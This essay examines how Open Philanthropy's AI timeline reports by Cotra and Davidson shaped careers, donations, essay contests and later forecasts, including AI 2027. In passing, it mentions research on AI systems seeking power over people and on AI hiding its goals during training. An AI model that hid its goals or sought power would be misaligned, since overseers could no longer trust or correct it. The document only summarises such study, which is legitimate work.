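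Only the third step depended on a forecast of AI's arrival, and Karnofsky gave no reasons for it. Klein pressed him on other points, asking whether growth would use up resources instead of creating them, whether human trials would still slow down new drugs, and whether people should simply not build such AI. He never asked where the date came from. Karnofsky mentioned the report on explosive growth, which supported his claim that AI could restart a feedback loop between resources, people and ideas. He didn't mention Cotra's report, brains, training compute or the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Listeners did hear that a team at Open Philanthropy had spent several years looking for weak points in the idea.

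Karnofsky said he was describing a serious possibility, not something he knew. When Klein asked what a convinced listener should do, he said he wished he had a better answer, then named two things that looked helpful: research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and finding more people who would take the situation seriously. He was inviting listeners into the field, but hesitantly, and added that most other things he could suggest might turn out to be either very good or very bad.

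Scott Alexander's essays reached people who already liked long arguments about AI. In 2022 he presented Cotra's method alongside Yudkowsky's attack on it and gave a lukewarm verdict. He joked that if natural and artificial designs are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and if compute drives progress fairly reliably, then "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it." His readers learned about both the brain comparison and the main objection to it, that machines may reach intelligence by such different means that the brain's computation is no guide to theirs.

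Alexander's 2023 essay on Davidson's takeoff model repeated the model's main forecast, that AI would go from 20% to 100% in about three years and become greatly superhuman within another year. But Alexander described the percentages as shares of jobs, whereas Davidson meant shares of cognitive tasks. AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every office without replacing a single worker, so someone who read only the essay would expect the three-year period to start later than Davidson meant.

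Alexander also warned readers that every number in the model was an educated guess at best, and that forecasters tend to adjust their inputs until the answer matches the current mood. He was suspicious of how well Davidson's date of 2043 fitted the mood of early 2023. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no established mood about takeoff speed for it to match. He also thought Davidson's guess that investors would wake up to AI around 2034 was already out of date.

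In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander called Cotra's report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s". He credited it with introducing ideas, such as "time horizons", that people now use without thinking of the report. Alexander is a good source on what people who follow AI were discussing, though his own essays helped make the report a landmark.

Long technical podcasts kept much more of the detail. Cotra's conversation with Filan covered the weights, the horizon lengths and the estimate of the brain's speed, but people who choose an AI safety research podcast are usually already interested in the subject. Open Philanthropy's own reading list put Karnofsky's blog posts alongside the reports so that readers could start with the shorter version.

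Introductory courses also spread the argument. In AGI Safety Fundamentals, a free course that many newcomers took from 2021 onwards, small groups met weekly with a facilitator to discuss set readings. The course used short pieces, including Karnofsky's summary of biological anchors, instead of the 200-page draft. Students who became convinced had read the argument but had also spent weeks discussing it with people who cared about AI safety, so even they would find it difficult to say which mattered more.

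### What 80,000 Hours told people choosing a career

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours was the most direct way for an argument to affect someone's choice of job, but it was recommending work on AI well before Cotra began her report. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* says that it has ranked risks from AI as the top problem since 2016. Readers who took this advice in 2021 or 2022 might have done so without either report, so the reports could only have made the advice more persuasive or urgent.

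In 2022 Benjamin Hilton rewrote the organisation's main article on AI risk for people who knew the website but not effective altruism, so few of its intended readers are likely to have read Cotra's draft on LessWrong. He used Carlsmith's framework, in which the danger is that capable AI systems that can plan and understand their own situation might seek power over people. The article also listed Cotra's forecast among several estimates of when such systems might arrive. Its central argument was about whether AI would be dangerous, and the timing reports helped show whether the danger would come soon enough for a reader to work on it.

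Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (2025) replaced Hilton's article, as Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. The new article's title still names the danger that Carlsmith analysed. However, the organisation's sense of urgency no longer fits Cotra's or Davidson's central dates. In *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI because it thought companies could plausibly develop AGI, meaning AI about as generally capable as people, by 2030. Cotra's model had given transformative AI about an 8% chance before that year, so anyone who took the 2020 forecast at face value would have found it hard to justify so sharp a turn.

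80,000 Hours gave a different reason for widening its list of AI problems beyond AI with the wrong goals. It said more problems had become apparent as AI advanced. Its staff could see in 2025 what Cotra had needed a model to forecast, so any influence her report had on the organisation's advice came in the first few years.

### What people said had drawn them in

Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, surveyed about 200 people to learn what brings people into work such as AI safety. Most were involved or interested in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety and preventing the worst pandemics. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that he and his colleagues invited only people whom they or their advisers knew and thought likely to do especially valuable work.

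Respondents said what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose asked about 34 organisations, publications and groups, and calculated the share of the total credit that each kind received. When asked separately about their few largest influences, respondents could also name people they had dealt with directly.

| What received the credit | Among the 34 listed items | When respondents could also name people |
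|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Conversations and other direct contact with particular people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

Respondents thus gave direct contact about twice as much credit as everything they had read. Still, the works of Yudkowsky and of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer were among the most influential items, level with organisations such as 80,000 Hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for years before Open Philanthropy's reports appeared, so many people had already gone from reading about AI risk to working on it.

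The survey can't measure the effect of Cotra's draft, because she posted it in the month the survey opened. Rose thought most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018. He also heard almost entirely from people who had stayed, so he learned little about readers who found the arguments off-putting. The categories also overlap. If a student read one of Karnofsky's posts and then talked to Cotra at a conference, the credit might go to the post, to Cotra or to the organisation that ran the conference. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a small group chose whom to invite, using quick and very uncertain judgements. Its members would naturally have known more people from their own circles, where personal contact was easy.

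The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was open to anyone in effective altruism and had about ten times as many respondents. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 16.3% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. Just over half said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. Podcasts accounted for 15.2% of the people who joined in 2020, more than in earlier years, which suggests that a long interview could reach newcomers. Asked what had the "largest influence" on their ability to do good, respondents put personal contact first and the 80,000 Hours website second, followed by the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups.

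These questions were about effective altruism as a whole, and many respondents worked on global poverty or animal welfare. The answers show how people usually entered the community from which AI safety drew many of its recruits, but they can't show that a forecast led anyone to work on AI rather than malaria.

80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, late enough to pick up any influence the reports had on their career plans. As might be expected from that group, 61% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been the most influential resource. When asked about programmes run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the community's groups and events, 64% said its online forum had been influential and 44% named its conferences. More respondents therefore named a place to read than a place to meet. But people also make friends and find jobs on the forum, and they discuss thousands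 of posts there, so the 64% figure doesn't show whether anyone changed career after reading Cotra's report.

### What machine learning researchers made of the arguments

People inside effective altruism are only some of the potential recruits. Machine learning researchers already have the skills that technical safety work needs, and most of them had no prior loyalty to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Vael Gates, who had interviewed about 100 AI researchers on these questions, and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, tested which introductions to AI risk such people liked. They described the pilot study in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*

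They picked authors at random from three leading 2021 machine learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Everyone went through the same eight readings and talks in a set order, which took about three and a half hours. They then rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The numbers below rank the items by preference, with 1 the highest, and items that scored about the same share a number.

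| Reading or talk | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, posts on ways of thinking about future AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about AI risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to take up safety | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell, essay on AI risk | 3 | 2 | 4 |
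| Paul Christiano, talk surveying alignment research | 4 | – | 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two pieces by Open Philanthropy's staff came last on the three ratings combined. Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism tend to like the pieces by Cotra, Carlsmith and Christiano, and said that they too thought highly of all three. In written comments, the researchers asked to hear from people who work on AI and wanted empirical evidence instead of speculation. They disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear.

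The participants saw the authors' names, so their ratings may reflect the authors' standing as well as the arguments. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are AI researchers, while Cotra and Carlsmith are not. But reputation can't explain the whole order. Christiano is an AI researcher, and his talk did poorly. Gates isn't an AI researcher and came second. However, Gates's talk was largely about the opinions of AI researchers, and participants may have been polite about it because Gates was running the study. One commenter suggested another explanation, that Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct about the possibility of human extinction. If so, a milder piece might get higher ratings without leading anyone to work on the most serious risks.

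Small differences in score are also unreliable because the sample was small. Steinhardt's posts had an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, and another commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if people liked the two equally. The fixed order might also have affected the scores, since someone who encounters Carlsmith's argument early may judge everything after it differently.

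The study is only indirect evidence about the forecasts. Cotra's essay in the study explained how a trained model might come to pursue the wrong goals, and it contained no biological anchors. The reading list included three pages of timelines and risk estimates, but Gates and Burns didn't collect ratings for them or measure whether anyone's beliefs or career plans changed. Still, the complaints about the essay apply at least as much to Cotra's report, which is speculative, depends on analogies with evolution, and came from a philanthropic foundation. Machine learning researchers who disliked those features in a half-hour reading are unlikely to have changed careers after reading a 200-page report that shares them.

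### People who name a report

The clearest personal account comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In the discussion that Yudkowsky started, Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate. He got a median of about 2030, 20 years earlier than hers. Another participant remembered him saying in a 2022 talk that he stood "on the shoulders of Ajeya Cotra", and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way.

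Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, people must start from a hunch and then look for inputs that support it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this. He thought working with the model had changed his own intuitions, but he found it hard to be sure. Another commenter didn't believe that Kokotajlo's later forecasts built on Cotra's at all.

Kokotajlo also told other people about the report. When they asked for his timelines, he first asked whether they had read it. If they had, he explained which of its numbers he would change, and if they hadn't, he described its framework. He may have introduced quite a few people to the argument this way. But he was already studying AI risk when Cotra posted her draft, so his account is evidence that the report changed his forecast, not that it brought him into the field.

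The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence was also in the field before 2020. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that when he has to give an opinion on timelines, he is influenced most by the line of work that Cotra began and by later measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. He thought Davidson's report had changed people's views more than further work on Cotra's assumptions would have. Yet he considered timelines unimportant for technical research beyond the fact that advanced AI "could be soon".

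A report that predicts an earlier arrival for AI can only recruit people who had expected it later. One participant in the same discussion remembered that around 2020 many people in effective altruism had longer timelines than Cotra's, and that some gave substantial probability to dates after 2100. These people are the most likely to have moved into AI safety because of her report. A student considering a 40-year career in AI safety in 2021 would have learned from Karnofsky's summary that the odds of transformative AI within that career were better than even. That is a good reason to choose the field, but nobody in the discussion described choosing it for that reason.

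### Did people follow the model or trust its authors?

The same former researcher believed that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy on these questions. He attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its power to hand out grants. He saw the same habit among Yudkowsky's followers and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

Yudkowsky also thinks much of the reports' influence came from the foundation's status. He compared the foundation to a passenger on a sinking ship, in "a much more expensive and serious-looking suit" than the man shouting about lifeboats, who announces that his experts see a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The other passengers listen to him because of the suit and never check the analysis. The comparison is partly a grievance, since Yudkowsky casts himself as the man shouting, but it fits how people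 encountered the reports. Klein's listeners had no analysis to check, and most readers of Karnofsky's summary were in no position to dispute an estimate of the brain's computing speed.

Kokotajlo used Cotra's method to reject her date instead of deferring to her. Technical reviewers did the same on a smaller scale when they argued that her training horizons were too long. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, which was a chance to see how many people were deferring to her. Those who trusted her would have moved their dates too, while those who used the model would have asked which inputs had changed and whether they agreed. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people did either.

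Readers who studied the argument still had to decide how much such a weak argument should change their views. The former researcher thought that someone with only vague opinions could reasonably change them a lot in response to an argument with even a weak connection to reality. A commenter disagreed, reasoning that if transformative AI were coming in 2050, we would expect good arguments for that date, but people produce bad arguments for every date, whatever the truth. A far-fetched argument for 2050 would therefore be barely any evidence for it, even if it were the best available. The former researcher agreed about arguments that far-fetched, but doubted that Cotra's framework was one of them. He gave it a "medium" chance of being a generally good way to think about the subject and expected many of its details to change. He thought it was reasonable to act on the possibility of early AI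 without copying her probabilities directly, which he considered a mistake.

How far the argument should move anyone therefore depends on how good the framework was, and a newcomer in 2021 could hardly have judged that alone. Most would have had to trust Cotra or a friend who had read her work. Machine learning researchers also relied on other people's judgement, but they trusted different people. The complaints that Gates and Burns collected suggest that a foundation's reputation did little to persuade these researchers, but that they would listen to a colleague who had trained models and had much the same worry. If people were persuaded mostly because they trusted the source, the reports would have recruited best among those who already respected Open Philanthropy, many of whom had been hearing since 2016 that AI was the most important problem to work on.

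## Did other donors give more because of the reports?

There is little public evidence that Cotra's or Davidson's report brought a new donor into AI safety. A forecast could persuade someone to start funding the field, persuade an existing donor to give sooner, or provide a respectable public reason for a decision already made. Public justifications are the easiest of these to document, but they add no money unless they convince someone else.

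### The Future Fund's offer

FTX's foundation, the Future Fund, made AI one of its top priorities in 2022, the only year it operated. That September Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund and had worked at Open Philanthropy, published his probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. He wanted to learn of any mistake quickly, because correcting it would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

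| Question | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Catastrophe from losing control of AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

He defined AGI as AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, or anything else that changed the world as much. He also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of these questions, and the same for the standard critique of his position. At least six smaller prizes of $15,000 or $50,000 would go to the most useful entries. A panel of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, could recommend prizes it thought he had wrongly refused.

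The announcement drew heavily on Open Philanthropy's research. Beckstead listed Cotra's draft, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Karnofsky's blog series among past works that would have won $200,000. He cited Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed to support his view that computers will eventually do what brains do. His starting probability matched Davidson's "semi-informative priors" report, which gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He summed up his position on how much compute AGI needs as "I dunno" and spread his probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from the compute the brain uses to a few orders of magnitude below evolution's. He noted that Cotra had studied the question much more deeply and reached a similar result. The announcement did not use Davidson's takeoff model, which came out four months later.

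He cited Open Philanthropy's work for specific claims, but wrote that he had believed the points about brains and starting probabilities "for a long time", and that he cited it so heavily partly because he knew it well. He pictured a yearly probability that falls by half between 2022 and 2100. Starting at about 1%, it adds up to roughly 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so he could have produced his published figures without Cotra's spreadsheet.

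Beckstead also didn't adopt Cotra's timelines. A month before the announcement, she had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, which implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043. Beckstead knew that her timelines had shortened but kept his own estimate for 2043 at 20%. A new essay that persuaded him to adopt her date would have won $500,000.

The offer was close to a written rule connecting a forecast to a budget, which is rare in this field, but he never wrote how much more the fund would spend on AI at 45% than at 20%. The probabilities were his own, and he warned that the rest of the team and its funders might not share them. In November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the team resigned, so nobody found out whether an essay could have changed how the fund spent its money. He then added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

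Some people thought the loss was serious. In the forum discussion *Question just to double-check*, one commenter argued that the largest funders in effective altruism still needed persuading that the risk of catastrophe from AGI was well over 35%. Another replied by citing a survey from the year before, in which four Open Philanthropy staff estimated the chance that AI pursuing the wrong goals would drastically reduce the value of the future. Two answered 50%, one 35% and one 6%. Four people can't represent a foundation, but with estimates that far apart, a contest entry that changed one grantmaker's mind might not have changed another's.

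### Open Philanthropy's own contest

Open Philanthropy took up the idea with much less money in March 2023, when it launched the AI Worldviews Contest. It offered $225,000 for six winners and posed nearly the same questions about AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped that people who had begun essays for the Future Fund would now publish them. An anonymous panel of staff judged the essays. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

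The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and for catastrophe from about 5% to 50%. The foundation told entrants that published work by Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson broadly represented the panel's views, so the reports served as a statement of the position to attack. Jason Schukraft, who worked at the foundation, announced the results in September. From 135 entries, as Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported, the judges chose these six:

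| Winner | Prize | Subject | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Timelines | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Risk | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly leap in ability and escape control |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Risk | AI that hides its goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
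| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Risk | Comparisons with past events give starting estimates of the danger |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Risk | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Risk | A different treatment of uncertainty lowers the estimated risk |

Two years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused the foundation of "predictably" giving all the money to critiques that argued for longer timelines and lower risk, while events were moving the other way. He is mostly right about risk. Even the essay on past events, which argued that concern about AI was reasonable, gave average estimates of human extinction by 2070 between 0.03% and 4%, below the panel's most optimistic figure for catastrophe. His claim about timelines is weaker. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on AGI by 2043, complained when the results came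 out that five of the six winners had written about risk. Only the essay on markets was about timelines, and it received $50,000 of the $225,000.

That essay's premise is that people who expect to be dead or much richer soon have less reason to save. If investors expected transformative AI, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. Rates were low, so either investors were wrong or transformative AI was not close. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, had published a rebuttal and didn't understand why the judges rated the essay so highly. Another commenter thought investors might rush to put money into AI, which could lower rates instead.

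When a reader asked whether the foundation was now less worried about AI, Schukraft replied that the essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He said the judges had looked for the best challenges to their worldview, so the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because some entrants challenged that worldview from the other side, including Marius Hobbhahn, whose essay kept Cotra's framework but argued for shorter timelines, and it didn't win. But Sanders's essay, which argued for later dates, lost too. He reasoned that a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and that AI companies' valuations and hiring were far below what that would justify. The results are at least as consistent with the judges preferring essays about risk, or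 essays they found well argued, as with their wanting later dates.

The foundation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks of human extinction. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's worldview on AI. According to a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, whereas Cotra's report predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. The commenter also wasn't excited by the entries to Open Philanthropy's essay contest, and had the impression that Open Philanthropy would never have held it if FTX had survived.

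If 135 essays, many by people who knew the reports well, barely changed the views of a panel whose job was to be open to persuasion, a single long report probably did little to persuade an experienced funder. People without settled views would be easier to persuade, but they seldom control large AI safety budgets.

### Donors who needed no report

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Both donors entered the field at least five years before Cotra posted her draft, when the best-known arguments were much more about why AI might be dangerous than about when it would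 arrive.

Two grantmaking funds also predate the draft. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, began in 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main contributor is Tallinn, began in 2019. It divides its money according to several people's evaluations of the applications. An earlier forecast date might raise the value of every AI safety application without changing their ranking much. The reports could therefore have increased this fund's total giving only by persuading Tallinn or another contributor to give more, and a donor whose wealth is growing might do that anyway.

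Tallinn became a major AI safety donor without any numerical forecast of this kind, but his example may not apply to later donors. The people who gave in 2012 were unusually willing to act on arguments that most of their peers thought eccentric. A more cautious donor in 2021 might have wanted a probability that a foundation had published and experts had reviewed. The organisations that advise cautious donors are therefore a better place to look for the reports' influence.

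### What advisers tell their donors

Founders Pledge is a charity that helps entrepreneurs decide where to give. Its members have pledged more than $10 billion and donated over $950 million across all causes. In June 2024 its researcher Tom Barnes published a guide to funding AI safety, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024). He wrote that highly capable general AI would probably arrive within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. He argued that companies were racing to build it and governments were not ready, and recommended four organisations working on resilience, law, international coordination and technical safety. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* explains that his main lesson from a secondment to the British government that year was how unprepared governments were.

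His summary names neither Cotra nor Davidson, but the 140-page version contains some of Open Philanthropy's ideas. A reader quoted a passage from it on "APS systems", Carlsmith's name for the kind of AI that he thought might seek power. When another reader asked what "advanced AI" meant, Barnes said he used it to mean effectively the same thing as "transformative AI". These terms suggest that he had absorbed the foundation's research. They are much weaker evidence that the research affected anyone's giving, because neither term implies when such AI would arrive, and by 2024 he could also draw on ChatGPT and his time in government.

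Founders Pledge's fund for catastrophic risks has a different rationale. *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* bases the fund on the charity's own research on conflict between great powers, and lists AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* again stresses tension between the United States and China. A donor could accept this rationale while believing that transformative AI was 50 years away.

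Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, did want a date, but took it from a survey of AI researchers. Its *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites the survey's 2022 finding of a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Cotra's median dates were earlier and therefore more urgent. Longview may have expected its donors to trust AI researchers more than another foundation's analyst, as the researchers in Gates and Burns's study did.

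The survey also shows that a donor would have lost little without Cotra's draft, because the survey itself was a respectable source for AI arriving around mid-century. It gave no reasons for its date, so a careful donor might have wanted Cotra's reasoning as well, but the date would have been much the same.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, presents its AI safety programme as basic science. It pays academics to work out how to test AI systems and make them reliable. People already use AI systems, so the case for funding this research doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will transform the world.

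### When a forecast tells a donor to wait

The reports might have mattered more to donors who already cared about AI and had to decide how quickly to spend. A simple model shows the direction. Suppose that savings earn 5% a year after inflation, that a grant does equally good work whenever the donor makes it, and that money becomes useless for AI safety once transformative AI arrives. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if

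*(1 + yearly return) × (1 − yearly chance of transformative AI) > 1*

A donor earning a 5% return should wait as long as the yearly chance of transformative AI is below about 4.8%. Cotra's 15% by 2036 works out at 1% a year from 2020, which is well below that limit, so the donor should wait. Her 2022 median of 2040 works out at 3.8% a year, so waiting is still slightly better. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 works out at 6.7% a year, so the donor should spend now.

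Cotra said she would save most of an extra $10 billion, which agrees with the arithmetic. A donor who took her 2020 forecast literally had little reason to hurry. But the model leaves out an important argument for giving early. Grants that train researchers produce benefits over many years, because those researchers go on to train others, and a young field may be unable to use a large sum that arrives all at once. This lowers the yearly chance at which a donor should start spending. A donor who holds shares in AI companies may earn far more than 5%, which raises that threshold.

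Davidson's takeoff model provided a different reason to give sooner. If takeoff lasts about three years, a donor who waits for unmistakable signs of it has only that long to find good projects and get results from them. But many of the donors who heard this argument in 2023 would already have been in a hurry after ChatGPT's release.

### The money from AI companies

In 2024 Open Philanthropy began working with other donors on a large scale. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other donors accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year. Dozens of partners had together made grants worth tens of millions of dollars on its advice. Much of the rest of the other donors' money had nothing to do with AI. The foundation's first pooled fund raised $104 million, partly from its own main funders, to reduce lead poisoning.

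Nearly all these donors had "fairly well-defined interests" when they began working with the foundation. The foundation mostly helped them find good grants in a field they had already chosen. It spent less time helping people choose a field, the decision for which a forecast would matter most. Some of the donors may have chosen AI years earlier after reading Karnofsky or Cotra. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the foundation's public grants database generally omits money from other donors.

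To show that the foundation had been right about AI early, Berger quoted Karnofsky's 10% estimate from 2016 and called it "very prescient". He could hardly have used Cotra's median of 2050 to show this in 2025, so even as a public justification, her report had become less useful than Karnofsky's earlier estimate.

Much larger donations may follow. In September 2026 Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. He said this was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The estimate covers giving to all causes, and the new donors may prefer medicine or education.

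Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, and Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If that means 5% of the whole company, the pledge is worth about $75 billion at this valuation.

The founders' interest in effective giving is much older than the reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, recalled that he and Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, discussed which charities do the most good while sharing a car to an event as doctoral students, a conversation KQED presents as the start of their friendship. Amodei and another founder, Chris Olah, were also two of the three advisers Karnofsky relied on in 2016 when he made AI a priority. These future donors influenced Open Philanthropy's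 views on when AI might arrive years before Cotra's report came out.

It is less clear whether the reports led Anthropic's employees to give more. Many joined after 2020, and some had probably come across the argument about biological anchors in a course or on a podcast. If a report helped persuade an engineer to join Anthropic in 2021, it may have helped create a donor five years later, although the money would come from the engineer's shares and no account of the donation would mention the report. Surveying these employees about what they had read before they joined would be an inexpensive way to find out.

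The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and draws its wealth from its stake in the company, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $25 billion, beginning with health and what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI's founders listed safe AI development among their aims in 2015, so the organisation had a public reason to fund such work long before either report appeared.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson now studies the effects of advanced AI, says its own research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Forethought did that research after Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, and it made the claim on a page asking for donations. Ralston's fund also invests in companies instead of making grants. Ralston could say which arguments changed his plans, and whether he read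 the takeoff model before anything by Forethought.

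## Which later forecasts were built on the reports?

Forecasters usually explain how they reached their numbers, so they left a better record than donors did of what they took from the reports. Daniel Kokotajlo's record begins in 2021, when he was studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, accepted Cotra's framework and attacked one number in it. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.)

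Kokotajlo asked readers to suppose that every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016. The largest training runs of the following years used about 10²³ FLOP, so they would have used about 10³⁵ there, which was roughly the middle of Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI. Anyone who agreed with her distribution should therefore put the odds at about 50% that developers in that world would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Kokotajlo put them at 90%, and said he would have answered 99% if he had ignored the views of people who disagreed.

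To support this he described five projects that such computers would allow. One was a game-playing program the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games. Another was a rerun of evolution, which Cotra had estimated would take 10⁴¹ FLOP. That was a million times more than his imaginary developers had, so he listed ways to reduce the computation needed, such as starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding reasoning instead of reproduction. He admitted that he was a philosopher, not an evolutionary biologist. But the exercise let readers see which belief to examine and what followed from it. Someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, ten years earlier than Cotra did.

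Kokotajlo's own estimate moved further. In a 2023 discussion under Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he put the training requirement at around 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ he attributed to Cotra and others. They expected AI to need a great deal of practice on long tasks, while he thought developers could train it mostly on short tasks and finish with a little practice on long ones. Cotra's gap shrinks by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a difference of seven orders of magnitude amounts to 17 or 18 years. That is most of the difference between her median of 2050 and his of about 2030, so he could have kept the rest of her model nearly unchanged.

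The commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who doubted that Kokotajlo's forecasts built on Cotra's also found it strange to give her the credit. Kokotajlo thought that her model had changed his intuitions, but that his intuitions still played a central role. His 2021 post fits this account. He got the 90% by imagining five projects, which he could have done without Cotra, and used her model to turn that number into a date. Using the model, he also saw that the date depended far more on that number than on his many smaller complaints about her report. The commenter's objection is stronger for the forecast that made Kokotajlo famous.

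### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. He has said that the project grew out of "What 2026 looks like", an unfinished year-by-year story about AI that he wrote in 2021. The scenario format therefore came from that story.

The dates come from a separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Its first method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks the AI can complete at a chosen success rate. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

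Nikola Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 250 working hours, or a month and a half. Growing from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. If each doubling takes four and a half months, the estimate he and Eli Lifland used, the ten take 45 months and end in December 2028. They also gave substantial weight to growth that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the ten doublings take 29 months and end in August 2027. The full simulation adds several adjustments, including one for AI's help with the research. Lifland was much less certain about the necessary horizon, which he thought could be anywhere from one month to 1,200 years on METR's tasks.

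In their second method, they estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. They then added time for the skills it leaves out, such as handling very large programs and working from vague instructions.

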